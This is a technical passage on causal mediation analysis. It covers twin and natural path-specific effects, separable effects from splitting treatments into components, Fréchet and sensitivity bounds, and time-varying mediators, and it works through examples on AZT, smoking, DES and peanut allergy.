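In the AZT example, the direct effect is 10 percentage points and there is no arrow from AZT to antibiotics. The paths through pneumonia together contribute 75 − 78 = −3 points. The table shows how twin and natural effects divide this −3.

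| | Pneumonia → survival | Pneumonia → antibiotics → survival | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin effects | −9 | +2.4 | +3.6 |
| Natural effects, if AZT never prevents pneumonia | −3 | 0 | none |
| Natural effects, if nobody would get pneumonia both with and without AZT | +5 | −8 | none |

The twin effects are the same in both cases because they don't depend on how L(a) and L(a*) overlap. In the last row, both twin effects have the opposite sign to the natural effects. The surprising positive 5 arises because AZT here changes who has pneumonia, while antibiotics still go to the patients who would have it with AZT. If AZT didn't change who has pneumonia, the patients with pneumonia would be the ones without antibiotics.

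Díaz proves that the proposed effects meet path-specific versions of the null and monotonicity criteria. Each is zero if its path carries no effect for anyone, and has the right sign if the path's effect has the same direction for everyone. This improves on the interventional indirect effect, but in the table's last row the direction varies between patients, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Do twin effects have the right size, sign and rank?

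*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compares twin effects with natural ones. The two are equal if the outcome model is linear and has no interaction between L and M. The same holds for log-linear models if the effects are expressed as ratios.

When there is an interaction, the gaps between the twin and natural effects on the two paths through L add up to at least the size of the remainder. The AZT remainder is 3.6 points, so at least one of the two twin effects differs from its natural effect by 1.8 points or more. A small remainder does not show that the twin effects are close to the natural ones, because errors on the two paths can cancel.

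Le and colleagues also derive an upper bound on each gap for yes-or-no outcomes, but its sharper version appears to be wrong. The proof assumes that changing L alters a person's outcome under her own mediator exactly when it does so under the randomly drawn mediator, which need not be true if L and M interact. Suppose L takes four equally likely values in a circle, treatment moves everyone one step forward, and M copies L. Let Y be 0 if M is one step ahead of L, and 1 otherwise. The natural effect along A → L → Y is then 1 and the twin effect is 0, so the gap is 1, but the bound is 0.5. This problem does not affect a simpler bound in the same paper, which uses only the fact that a probability lies between 0 and 1.

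The researchers then simulated 320 combinations of parameters for each type of variable, including cases where effects differ in sign between individuals. The table gives their results for a continuous M.

| L | Y | Ranking of paths differs | Sign differs, A → L → Y | Sign differs, A → L → M → Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Continuous | 37.5% | 8.1% | 18.8% |
| Binary | Continuous | 59.7% | 13.1% | 23.3% |
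| Continuous | Binary | 47.8% | 27.5% | 18.4% |
| Binary | Binary | 56.2% | 24.1% | 36.7% |

Rankings differed more often as the correlation between L(a) and L(a*) became more negative, which fits the AZT example. This correlation can't be estimated from any data. The size of the remainder didn't predict disagreements in sign or ranking. When L and Y were both binary, signs often differed, but the gaps in those cases were typically below 0.05.

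Le and colleagues didn't base the parameters on any application, so these percentages are not error rates for real studies. The rows with a binary L also need checking. The paper's printed distribution for the twins doesn't match that of L and sometimes gives probabilities below 0 or above 1. This may be only a misprint. The abstract also gives 56% as the highest rate for rankings, although the results include 59.7%. Still, the AZT numbers are enough to show that a twin effect can't safely replace a natural one for deciding which path matters most.

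### Single-world mixtures

Nabi and Benkeser keep the natural effect and look for conditions under which they can express it in a single world. Their baseline marker S, introduced earlier to replace M(a*), can also replace M(a). In one of their examples, M is a protective level of antibodies and S is a person's ability to reach that level when vaccinated.

The students' type in the original 0.25 example is exactly such a marker. The first type does extra homework in the program, and the second never does. We can now compare the natural and interventional versions of the same mean:

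$$\begin{aligned}
E[Y(a^*,M(a))]&=\sum_m E[Y(a^*,m)\mid S=m]\,P(S=m),\\
E[Y(a^*,G(a))]&=\sum_m E[Y(a^*,m)]\,P(S=m).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line is a single-world mixture, in which only the students who would do extra homework in the program get it. Their results don't depend on the extra homework, so the indirect effect is correctly zero. In the second line, half of all students get extra homework regardless of their type, which produces the 0.25.

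Nabi and Benkeser recover the ordinary mediation formula without observing S if treatment is unrelated to S given the covariates, and the outcome doesn't depend on S given treatment, the mediator and the covariates. They also require the usual absence of confounding within groups defined by S. The condition on the outcome largely replaces cross-world independence, but data could refute it if someone measured S. This condition fails for the students because the two types respond differently to the same homework, so the school would have to record each student's type.

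## Can splitting the treatment into components replace nested counterfactuals?

Robins and Richardson avoid nested counterfactuals by changing the treatment, whereas methods that use random draws change the mediator. They began with the puzzle that no experiment on A, M and Y can measure E[Y(a, M(a\*))], yet Pearl argued for its importance by describing what looks like an ordinary randomized experiment.

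Robins and Richardson retell his argument with cigarettes. A trial randomly assigned smokers to quit or continue (A) and recorded high blood pressure (M) and heart attacks (Y). Nicotine-free cigarettes will go on sale next year, and we want to forecast the rate of heart attacks if all smokers switch to them. Suppose nicotine affects heart attacks only through blood pressure, and nothing else in cigarettes affects blood pressure. Smokers who switch will then have the blood pressure they would have had as nonsmokers, so the forecast is E[Y(a, M(a\*))]. Researchers could check the forecast by giving the new cigarettes to a random sample of smokers.

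This experiment doesn't set anyone's blood pressure. It removes an ingredient, and ingredients don't appear in the graph of A, M and Y.

### Nicotine and everything else

The expanded graph adds two components of the treatment, nicotine (N) and everything else in a cigarette (O), with the arrows A → N → M → Y and A → O → Y. In today's data N = O = A, because people smoke either ordinary cigarettes or none. But a manufacturer could separate the two components, and the forecast is then the mean of Y(N=a\*, O=a), an ordinary potential outcome.

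Nobody in the records has N = a\* and O = a, so the records would seem to be useless for this forecast. Robins and Richardson show that they are enough if A is randomized and three further conditions hold:

- **The components make up the treatment.** N and O equal A in the data, and setting both to one value does the same as setting A to it.
- **Other ingredients don't affect the mediator.** Without nicotine, the distribution of M is the same whether O is a or a\*.
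- **Nicotine affects the outcome only through the mediator.** With O = a, people with the same value of M have the same distribution of Y whether N is a or a\*.

The last condition also requires that M and Y have no hidden common cause. Otherwise, people who have high blood pressure with nicotine could differ in other ways from people who have it without nicotine.

The derivation takes three lines:

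$$\begin{aligned}
E[Y(N{=}a^*,O{=}a)]&=\sum_m E[Y(N{=}a^*,O{=}a)\mid M(N{=}a^*,O{=}a)=m]\,P(M(N{=}a^*,O{=}a)=m)\\
&=\sum_m E[Y(N{=}a,O{=}a)\mid M(N{=}a,O{=}a)=m]\,P(M(N{=}a^*,O{=}a^*)=m)\\
&=\sum_m E[Y\mid A=a,M=m]\,P(M=m\mid A=a^*)
\end{aligned}$$

The first line follows from the rules of probability. The second uses the last two conditions to replace a combination of component values that nobody has with combinations that occur. The third uses randomization and the fact that both components equal A. This gives the mediation formula without assuming that cross-world independence holds or that anyone could set blood pressure.

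The conditions are claims about what would happen if somebody separated the treatment's components, so data collected without separating them cannot support the conditions. Anyone can copy the column for A twice and label the copies N and O. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (by Robins, Richardson and Shpitser) points out that such data fit the expanded graph automatically. The graph is meaningful only if N and O stand for real components of the treatment.

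The nicotine story shows why the natural effect matters. Researchers who accept only the single-world model also need the story's assumptions to identify the effect, while those who already accept the independent-noise model do not.

### The four-arm trial

Once nicotine-free cigarettes exist, researchers can randomize N and O separately. The table applies this experiment to the two hypothetical smoking populations from earlier. In the first, a substance U links nonsmokers' blood pressure to smokers' heart attacks, and in the second nothing links them.

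| Arm | High blood pressure, both populations | Heart attacks, first population | Heart attacks, second population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Both components | 75% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Other ingredients only | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Nicotine only | 75% | 0% | 0% |

The first two arms repeat the existing trial. The mediation formula, applied to their results, predicts a heart attack rate of 25% in the third arm, which is right in the second population and wrong in the first. Blood pressure in the third arm is as predicted in both populations. But in the first population, nobody with high blood pressure in that arm has a heart attack, whereas half of those with high blood pressure do in the arm with both components. The third condition is therefore false in the first population, and U, which was undetectable before, is now an ordinary confounder.

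The prediction could fail because nicotine acts directly on the heart or because M and Y share a hidden cause, and the failure alone wouldn't show why. Two more arms, one with ordinary cigarettes and one with none, would test whether N and O together amount to smoking.

The trial can also measure the natural effect when the formula is wrong. If, in every individual, nicotine affects Y only through blood pressure and the other ingredients don't affect blood pressure, then Y(N=a\*, O=a) equals Y(a, M(a\*)) for each person, even if M and Y are confounded. The formula's conditions concern only averages and distributions, so they don't guarantee this equality.

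Robins, Richardson and Shpitser give a more realistic example of the same failure. Some villagers join a trial (A) that randomly assigns ivermectin (M), a drug for river blindness, and gives participants access to a clinic that treats one of its side effects. Other villagers buy the drug in shops and have no clinic. The outcome is poor vision (Y). The natural direct effect of the trial is then the effect of opening a clinic while people keep choosing the drug as they do now. Villagers who readily take medicine are more likely to buy ivermectin outside the trial and more likely to accept the clinic's treatment inside it, so the mediation formula fails. But the clinic is a component that anyone can understand, and opening one outside the trial would measure the effect. (Villagers would have to decide about ivermectin before hearing of the clinic.)

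### Which component affects L?

Suppose smoking also causes inflamed arteries (L), which affect both blood pressure and heart attacks. L is then a recanting witness for the natural direct effect. Robins and Richardson consider expanded graphs in which nicotine, the other ingredients, or both cause L.

Take some invented numbers. Inflammation occurs in 20% of nonsmokers and 60% of smokers.

| | High blood pressure among nonsmokers | Heart attacks among smokers with normal pressure | Heart attacks among smokers with high pressure |
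|---|---|---|---|
| No inflammation | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Inflammation | 50% | 20% | 40% |

With nicotine-free cigarettes, 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13% of people without inflammation would have a heart attack, compared with 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 30% of people with inflammation, so the forecast depends on how many people have inflammation.

If only nicotine causes inflammation, the share is 20%, as for nonsmokers:

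$$\sum_{l,m}E[Y\mid a,l,m]\,P(m\mid a^*,l)\,P(l\mid a^*)=0.8\times13\%+0.2\times30\%=16.4\%.$$

If only the other ingredients cause it, the share is 60%, as for smokers:

$$\sum_{l,m}E[Y\mid a,l,m]\,P(m\mid a^*,l)\,P(l\mid a)=0.4\times13\%+0.6\times30\%=23.2\%.$$

If both components do, the records don't show how common inflammation would be with one component but not the other, so the forecast could be anything from 13% to 30%.

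If N is nicotine and O is everything else in the cigarette, at most one of these graphs is correct, and a four-arm trial could test them against each other. Both formulas can be useful at once if we split the cigarette further. Suppose nicotine directly affects only blood pressure, tar only inflammation, and the remaining ingredients only heart attacks. Then 16.4% is the forecast for a cigarette without nicotine or tar, and 23.2% for one without nicotine.

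None of the three possibilities identifies the natural direct effect, because no cigarette can give one person both L(a) and L(a\*).

### The equivalence theorem

Robins, Richardson and Shpitser generalize the three-ingredient cigarette to any graph. Put a separate component on every arrow that leaves A. For a set of paths ρ without a recanting witness, set each component to a if its arrow is live and to a\* if it is blocked. Their theorem has two parts:

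1. The resulting outcome equals the path-specific counterfactual Y^ρ(a) for every person.
2. If the single-world model holds for the expanded graph and there are no hidden common causes, the distribution of this outcome is the same product of conditional frequencies that the independent-noise model gives.

If the components are real, every path-specific effect identified under the independent-noise model can therefore be interpreted as the effect of an ordinary intervention on them. This correspondence also holds in graphs with hidden common causes, where the component version must also pass the check for recanting districts.

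With a recanting witness, the two approaches define different effects, because a component can take only one value. The nested counterfactual is still defined but has no identifying formula, while the effect defined by the components may have one. In a graph without hidden common causes, existing data on A identify the arms with N ≠ O if and only if no variable receives arrows from both N and O.

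### Competing events

Components are particularly useful in studies where people may die. If a patient would be alive next year with treatment (a) but dead without it (a\*), her blood pressure next year has no value under a\*, so we can't assign that value to her under a. A patient who receives a mixture of components has a single medical history, so this problem doesn't arise.

Stensrud, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events*, study competing events, which make the outcome impossible. In their hypothetical three-year trial, prostate cancer kills 200 of 1,000 patients on placebo and 100 of 1,000 on treatment, while other causes kill 50 and 150, respectively. The treatment may protect against cancer, or it may reduce cancer deaths only by increasing deaths from other causes.

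The usual alternatives don't solve this problem. A controlled direct effect would require preventing all deaths from other causes, which nobody knows how to do. One could instead compare only patients who would avoid other causes of death under either treatment, but no one can tell who they are.

Stensrud and colleagues split the treatment into a component that acts on cancer deaths and one that acts on other deaths. A separable direct effect is the effect of changing the first component while the second stays fixed, and a separable indirect effect is the effect of changing the second while the first stays fixed. The effects of changing one component and then the other add up to the total effect.

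Identifying the components' separate effects from a trial of the whole treatment relies on assumptions called dismissible component conditions. Among patients who are still alive and have the same baseline covariates, the component for other deaths must not change the current risk of dying from cancer, and the component for cancer must not change the current risk of dying from something else. An unmeasured common cause of both kinds of death, such as smoking, would violate the conditions.

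Let h_Y(s | a, c) be the risk of dying from cancer in month s among patients still alive, and h_D(s | a, c) the corresponding risk for other causes, which we count first within each month. With the cancer component at a and the other at a\*, the risk of a cancer death by month k is

$$\sum_c P(c)\sum_{s=1}^{k}h_Y(s\mid a,c)\prod_{j=1}^{s}\big[1-h_D(j\mid a^*,c)\big]\prod_{j=1}^{s-1}\big[1-h_Y(j\mid a,c)\big].$$

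We can get a rough answer for the imagined trial by treating the three years as one interval and ignoring covariates. Among treated patients, 100 of the 850 who do not die of other causes die of cancer. If only 5% of treated patients died of other causes, as on placebo, 0.95 × 100/850 = 11.2% would die of cancer. The direct effect would then account for 8.8 points of the 10-point reduction, and the other 1.2 points would come from more patients dying of something else first.

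The real application concerns diethylstilbestrol (DES), an estrogen. DES suppresses testosterone, which should slow the cancer, but it also promotes clotting, which should raise cardiovascular deaths. Stensrud and colleagues compared 125 patients on a high dose with 127 on placebo, adjusting for age, daily activity, hemoglobin and earlier cardiovascular disease.

| Treatment | Three-year risk of prostate cancer death | 95% interval |
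|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 21% | 15% to 28% |
| DES | 14% | 8% to 20% |
| DES without its effect on other deaths | 15% | 9% to 21% |

Only 1 of the 7 points is indirect, and a second estimator also gives 1 point. They conclude that DES reduces cancer deaths mostly by suppressing testosterone. The intervals are wide, but splitting DES into components is believable because castration and some newer drugs stop testosterone production without the cardiovascular risk.

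Splitting the treatment can also help when the outcome, such as quality of life, is undefined after death. If one component doesn't affect survival, the same patients survive whichever value it takes, and we can compare their quality of life. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) applies the splitting approach to test scores and lists such conditional separable effects among the approach's extensions.

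Later work relaxes the original setup. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) allows the components to affect common causes of the two events, and gives conditions under which the effects still count as direct and indirect. *Causal mediation analysis for a time-to-event endpoint* (2026) divides chemotherapy into a component that causes toxicity and one that affects survival, for instance by killing cancer cells. It notes that the effects are well defined even when the dismissible component conditions fail, as long as the interventions on the components are.

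### What if there are no components?

The main objection is that few treatments can be split so neatly. Stensrud and colleagues give statins as a hard case. These drugs lower cholesterol, which reduces cardiovascular deaths and may also reduce dementia, so both effects seem to work through the same mechanism. To separate them, the researchers imagine an implant that carries cholesterol past the small vessels of the brain. They consider the resulting effect well defined but admit that such a convoluted device makes it hard to judge whether the identifying conditions hold.

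Robins and Richardson construct a harder case. In their hypothetical, nicotine acts on receptors in the neck that control blood pressure and on identical receptors in the heart, and the body makes its own nicotine. An intervention would have to keep the cigarette's nicotine away from the neck without blocking the body's own. They suggest chemically tagging the nicotine in cigarettes and placing a "nano-cage" in the neck that catches only tagged molecules. A critic could fairly call this far-fetched, but they say the exercise helps us recognize far-fetched interventions.

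Some applications describe the components only by their effects. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* analyzes a trial in which eating peanuts lowered infants' risk of peanut allergy by 11.8 percentage points. It supposes that one component of peanuts works through a measured immune response and another works in other ways. The estimated separable and natural direct effects are both 6.6 points because they are calculated with the same formula. Calling the effect separable adds little unless someone can say what the two components are, because otherwise no one would know what to feed the infants in the four-arm trial.

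Splitting a treatment is more credible when it already combines distinct components, as surgery under anesthesia does. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation* (2025) separates the effects of surgery and anesthesia on developmental and behavioral disorders in children, even though its data contain no surgery without anesthesia. The method still requires one of the two to act only through measured intermediate variables.

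Defenders can reply that if we can't name the component, our question is vague. If we ask for the effect of smoking "not through blood pressure" but can't say what would be removed from the cigarette, we haven't said which change we want to predict. The inflammation example supports them, since 16.4% and 23.2% are both reasonable answers until someone specifies the product. Stensrud and colleagues likewise argue that imagining a trial of the cholesterol implant would clarify what people mean when they debate whether statins protect against dementia.

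The reply is convincing for forecasts but less so for explanations. A biologist may want to know how much of nicotine's harm comes from the neck and how much from the heart, even if nobody could build the cage. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* similarly objects that separable effects have no mediational interpretation when treatment affects a confounder of M and Y. In the smoking example, if nicotine causes inflammation, the separable indirect effect includes every path through inflammation. If the other ingredients cause it, the effect includes only A → M → Y. Neither is the effect of all paths through blood pressure. Someone who wants that effect still needs the nested counterfactual and the assumptions that identify it.

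## What can still be said about an effect that is not identified?

When an effect is not identified, the data can't determine its value, but they may still rule out many values. Bounds are the lowest and highest values of the effect that are compatible with the data and a stated set of assumptions. They don't narrow to a single value as the sample grows.

A sensitivity analysis shows how the answer changes as an assumption fails by a stated amount. The question about AZT and antibiotics illustrates both ideas. The unknown there was v, the percentage of patients who would get pneumonia both with and without AZT:

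$$\text{survival}=65+0.4v\ \text{percent}.$$

This line is a sensitivity analysis. The bounds are its values at the two ends, v = 0 and v = 20, which are the 65% and 73% found earlier. If survival without AZT is 78%, as in the antibiotic lottery example, the natural direct effect lies between −13 and −5 percentage points, so we know it is negative even though it is not identified.

### Bounds from the overlap of two groups

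Robins and Richardson derive bounds for binary variables without assuming cross-world independence. They keep the single-world model, so M and Y have no ordinary hidden common cause. Their result follows from a fact about any two groups in a population. If the groups make up shares p and q, the share that belongs to both lies between

$$\max(0,\,p+q-1)\quad\text{and}\quad\min(p,\,q).$$

These limits are called Fréchet bounds. In the enzyme example, the missing mean is the sum of two such overlaps:

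$$E[Y(a,M(a^*))]=P(Y(a,0)=1,\,M(a^*)=0)+P(Y(a,1)=1,\,M(a^*)=1).$$

The first term is the share of patients who would both lack the enzyme if untreated and recover on the drug without the enzyme. We know what share of patients meets each condition, but not what share meets both.

| Enzyme if untreated | Share of patients | Recovery if everyone took the drug and had this enzyme level | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
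|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Present | 40% | 80% | 20% | 40% |

The mean therefore lies between 0.20 and 0.80. Subtracting 0.24, the proportion who recover without the drug, puts the natural direct effect between −0.04 and 0.56, compared with 0.32 from the mediation formula.

Robins and Richardson derive the same limits slightly differently. They first bound the recovery rate within each untreated enzyme group, which here gives 0 to 2/3 for patients without the enzyme and 1/2 to 1 for those with it. Weighting these bounds by group size gives a lower limit of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.20 and an upper limit of 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.80.

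*Bounds for causal mediation effects* derives these limits from the Fréchet bounds but warns that they may not be sharp, meaning that there may be no population that reaches them. With one binary mediator this caution seems unnecessary, because we can describe a population at each end. At the lower end, patients who would lack the enzyme if untreated recover on the drug only if they have the enzyme. The other patients always recover on the drug if they lack the enzyme, but only half of them recover if they have it. This population is strange, but its overall recovery rates are still 40% and 80%. It also matches the records if patients' enzyme levels on the drug are unrelated to which of these two groups they belong to.

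### Bounds with a recanting witness

The same arithmetic applies to the two models that no experiment can tell apart. Along the path A → L → M → Y, the outcome is 0 only if L(a\*), L(a) and a fair coin are all 0. L is 0 for 1/3 of people without treatment and 2/3 with it, so L(a\*) and L(a) are both 0 for between max(0, 1/3 + 2/3 − 1) = 0 and 1/3 of people. The coin halves this share, so the probability that Y = 0 is between 0 and 1/6.

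The all-change model is at the lower end of the range and the one-change model at the upper end. Without treatment the probability is 1/6, so the effect along the path lies between 0 and 1/6. Experiments therefore show that treatment doesn't lower the average of Y along this path.

*On Partial Identification of the Natural Indirect Effect* (Miles, Kanki and colleagues, 2017) generalizes this method to any measured, discrete L that treatment affects, under the independent-noise model. If L is binary, the overlap is the only unknown. If L has more levels, a computer searches for the joint distributions of L(a) and L(a\*) that minimize and maximize the mean.

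Assuming a monotone response maximizes the overlap of a binary L, so the resulting estimate is one end of the interval. Miles and colleagues describe it as the upper end. This is correct for AZT, where the estimate is 73%, but it would be the lower end if antibiotics harmed patients with pneumonia.

### What each assumption contributes

The table shows the enzyme example under successively weaker assumptions.

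| Assumptions | Recovery on the drug with the untreated enzyme level | Natural direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Single-world model, and the drug never removes the enzyme | 0.35 to 0.80 | 0.11 to 0.56 |
| Single-world model | 0.20 to 0.80 | −0.04 to 0.56 |
| The drug is randomized | 0 to 1 | −0.24 to 0.76 |

Monotonicity, the assumption in the second row that the drug never removes the enzyme, makes the effect positive. Under this assumption, the 40% of patients who have the enzyme untreated are among the 75% who have it on the drug. Those 75% also include the 60% of all patients who have the enzyme on the drug and recover, so the two groups share at least 25% of all patients (40 + 60 − 75). The 25% of patients who lack the enzyme on the drug also lack it untreated, and 40% of them, or 10% of all patients, recover on the drug. The shared group and this 10%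 together make up at least 35% of all patients.

Even when M and Y may share any hidden cause, the data can still limit the missing mean, though they don't in the last row. *Improved sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator–outcome confounding* (Sjölander and Waernbaum, 2024) gives an example in which 90% of treated people have the mediator and a positive outcome, and 31% of people would lack the mediator if untreated. At least 59% (90% minus 31%) would therefore have a positive outcome if treated with their mediator kept at its untreated value. Since 54% have a positive outcome without treatment, the natural direct effect is at least 5 percentage points, however strong the hidden confounding.

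A treatment-affected confounder widens the bounds more if we also drop cross-world independence. With AZT, 65% of patients would survive if nobody took antibiotics and 85% if everyone did. Without AZT, 80% take no antibiotics. Between 45% and 65% of patients would therefore take none without AZT and also survive on AZT alone, while between 5% and 20% would take antibiotics without AZT and also survive on both drugs. Adding these, survival with AZT and the antibiotic use that would occur without it lies between 50% and 85%, instead of between 65% and 73%. The natural direct effect could then be anything from −28 to +7 points. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Phiri published this kind of bound in 2014, and Miles and colleagues extended it to mediators with more than two levels. They note that it remains valid if a hidden variable such as frailty affects both L and Y, which the narrower interval does not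 allow.

With two ordered mediators, *Bounds for causal mediation effects* gives new limits for the effect along A → Y alone, again without cross-world independence. Each term is now an overlap of three groups, and adding the terms no longer gives sharp limits. In some numerical examples, these limits extend beyond those that allow for hidden confounding, although assuming there is none can't make more values possible. Both sets of limits are valid, so an analyst can take the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits.

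The same paper finds that separable and natural direct effects have identical bounds if researchers assume only that treatment is randomized. Splitting the treatment into components then doesn't narrow the bounds.

### Intervals from two studies

The paper applies its bounds to 530 infants from the peanut trial. The reference treatment is eating peanuts, so the direct effect is the increase in allergy risk from avoiding peanuts while the immune response stays as it would be if the child ate them. The immune response is measured as the ratio of two antibodies at 60 months. A second analysis adds the same ratio at 30 months as an earlier mediator.

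| Assumptions | One measurement (percentage points) | Two measurements (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full identification | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| No hidden confounding, but no cross-world independence | just below 0 to about 25 | 0 to 27.7 |
| Randomization only | −32.2 to 41.3 | −5.1 to 94.9 |

The two lower limits in the last row can't be right. Only 1.9% of the infants who ate peanuts developed the allergy, so avoiding peanuts can't lower that risk by more than 1.9 points. The lower limit of exactly 0 is also worth checking, because the formula subtracts those 1.9 points from a sum, and the result is 0 only if the sum is also 1.9 points. The paper says this interval suggests a positive direct effect, but that seems too strong, because the lower limit would fall below zero if the sum were any smaller.

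The 2015 preprint *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect*, by Miles and colleagues, compares assumptions using data on 6,627 HIV patients in Nigeria. The treatment was a regimen based on AZT rather than tenofovir, and the outcome was virologic failure. The mediator was whether patients took more than 95% of their doses in the second six months. Toxicity and adherence in the first six months were confounders that the treatment could affect.

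The estimated indirect effect depended heavily on how the analysis treated these confounders:

- Ignoring them gave a very small, statistically significant negative effect.
- Assuming no interaction between them and later adherence gave a significant positive effect, though a test suggested that this assumption was false.
- Assuming a monotone response gave an imprecise estimate that was not significant.
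- Without cross-world independence, the intervals were wide and always included zero.

In this study, dropping cross-world independence widened the interval more than dropping the assumptions about toxicity and early adherence did. With independent noise and no further assumption about these confounders, the confidence interval for the bounds was narrower than the one for the monotone estimate. Once sampling error is included, a point estimate therefore isn't necessarily more informative than bounds.

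### A sensitivity analysis for hidden confounders

Assumption-free bounds allow for any hidden confounder, however implausible. The bounds in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2016) let the analyst limit how strong the confounder is. Let U be everything hidden that affects both the mediator M and the outcome Y. Treatment is independent of U in the whole population, but not among people with the same M, because treatment and U both affect M.

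This is why the mediation formula goes wrong. For each value of M, it averages the outcome over the mix of U among treated people, when it should use the mix among untreated people:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{formula:}\quad &\sum_m P(m\mid a^*)\sum_u P(Y=1\mid a,m,u)\,P(u\mid a,m)\\
\text{truth:}\quad &\sum_m P(m\mid a^*)\sum_u P(Y=1\mid a,m,u)\,P(u\mid a^*,m)
\end{aligned}$$

Two parameters limit the error. Both are the largest values over all levels of M, and neither can be below 1.

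- δ is the ratio of the highest to the lowest probability of the outcome across values of U, among treated people with the same M.
- γ is the largest ratio of P(u | a, m) to P(u | a\*, m), which measures how much more common a value of U can be among treated people.

In the worst case, U has one value that is good for recovery and one that is bad. If a share w of treated people have the good value, at least w/γ of untreated people do. The formula can then exceed the truth by a factor of at most

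$$\frac{1+(\delta-1)w}{1+(\delta-1)w/\gamma}\ \le\ \frac{\gamma\delta}{\gamma+\delta-1}=BF.$$

The left side increases with w and reaches the limit at w = 1. Ding and VanderWeele call this limit the bounding factor (BF). In the enzyme example, the natural direct effect is therefore at least 0.56/BF − 0.24.

| γ and δ both equal to | BF | Lower limit of the natural direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
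| 1.5 | 1.13 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 2.29 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 2.78 | −0.04 |

The limit reaches zero when BF = 0.56/0.24 = 2.33. BF is never larger than either parameter, so a confounder could explain away the effect only if both parameters exceeded 2.33. At least one would also have to reach about 4.1.

To illustrate these parameters, suppose half the patients carry a gene. Without the drug, the gene raises the share of patients with the enzyme from 20% to 60%. With the drug, the gene raises it from 60% to 90%. Among patients on the drug, carriers recover 20% of the time without the enzyme and 70% with it, compared with 45% and 95% for non-carriers. These numbers reproduce the original records.

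Among patients with the enzyme, noncarriers make up 40% of those on the drug and 25% of the untreated, so γ = 0.40/0.25 = 1.6. The largest ratio of recovery rates is δ = 0.45/0.20 = 2.25. The bounding factor is 1.6 × 2.25/2.85 = 1.26, which gives a lower limit of 0.20 for the natural direct effect. This limit is correct but conservative, because someone who could observe the gene would calculate an effect of 0.285.

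*Interval identification of natural effects in the presence of outcome-related unmeasured confounding* (2024) notes that this method does not need cross-world independence given the measured covariates. U may include cross-world confounders, such as the substance that linked nonsmokers' blood pressure to smokers' heart attacks. But U must be independent of treatment given the measured covariates, so the method does not cover confounders that treatment affects.

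Ding and VanderWeele apply the method to a genetic variant that might raise the risk of lung cancer both through smoking and in other ways. An earlier study had estimated a direct risk ratio of 1.72, with a 95% interval from 1.34 to 2.21. To explain away the estimate, both parameters would have to exceed 1.72 and at least one would have to exceed 2.83. For the lower confidence limit, the thresholds are 1.34 and 2.02.

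The variant is only weakly associated with smoking, so Ding and VanderWeele consider γ no larger than 1.40. Then δ would have to be at least 8.93 to explain away the lower confidence limit. They also print a threshold of 11.47 for the estimate, but this must be a mistake. With γ at most 1.40, BF can't exceed 1.40, so no value of δ could explain away a ratio of 1.72.

Sjölander and Waernbaum show that the lower limit is not the tightest possible, although the earlier paper's title calls it "sharp". In their example, the mean outcome under treatment with the untreated mediator is 0.81. The correct bounding factor gives a lower limit of 0.44, which is looser than the 0.59 available without assuming any limit on confounding. Their method, which requires a binary mediator, combines both kinds of information and gives limits of 0.65 and 0.90. In a million simulated distributions, it usually didn't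 improve the lower limit, but in 4% of them it moved the limit more than 20% closer to the truth.

### When the bounds are too wide

Bounds that drop cross-world independence become less useful as the mediator gets more levels. Suppose the enzyme has ten equally common levels in untreated patients, and the recovery rate on the drug is between 10% and 90% at each level. The overlap at each level can then be as small as 0 or as large as 10%, so the missing mean can be anything from 0 to 1. Recording only "low" and "high" would give a narrower interval, but that interval might not contain the true mean. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* warns that the discarded detail can act as a confounder that treatment affects.

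Whether an interval is too wide depends on the decision. A manufacturer considering a version of the drug that doesn't stimulate the enzyme needs to know how many patients would recover on it. Under the single-world model, between 20% and 80% would. That range includes both the 24% who recover without the drug and the 70% who recover on the existing one, so it doesn't show whether the new version is better than either. If the existing drug never removes the enzyme, at least 35% would recover on the new version, which makes it better than no drug. Choosing between the two drugs would still require a stronger assumption or a trial of the new one.

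## What changes when treatments and mediators repeat over time?

So far, each person has received a single treatment once. Many treatments continue for months or years, and early results influence both later treatment and later behavior. Suppose the exam program now runs over two terms:

- A₀ is the program in the first term, M₀ is extra homework in that term, and L₁ is the result of a mid-year test.
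- A₁ is the program in the second term, M₁ is extra homework in that term, and Y is the final exam.

The mid-year result affects how much homework a student does afterwards and how well she does in the final exam. It may also affect whether her teachers put her in the program for the second term.

### Why neither regression works

L₁ confounds the relationship between second-term homework and the exam, and it also transmits part of the first-term program's effect. Adjusting for L₁ blocks that part of the effect, but leaving it out keeps the confounding. Confidence poses the same problem in the JOBS II trial.

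Suppose a lottery decides who is in the program each term. Ignoring first-term homework for now, let

$$L_1=2A_0+U_L,\qquad M_1=A_1+L_1+U_M,\qquad Y=L_1+M_1+U_Y,$$

where the noise terms are independent and U_L and U_M have the same variance. The first-term program adds 2 marks along A₀ → L₁ → Y and another 2 through second-term homework.

| | A₀ | A₁ | M₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect on Y, other than through later homework | 2 | 0 | 1 |
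| Coefficient in a regression with L₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coefficient in a regression without L₁ | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Both regressions give the wrong estimate for A₀. The one without L₁ also exaggerates the benefit of homework and makes the second-term program look harmful. Among students who do the same amount of homework, those in the program tend to have done worse on the mid-year test, because the program raised their homework to the level that higher-scoring students reach without it.

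### Choosing paths for a treatment history

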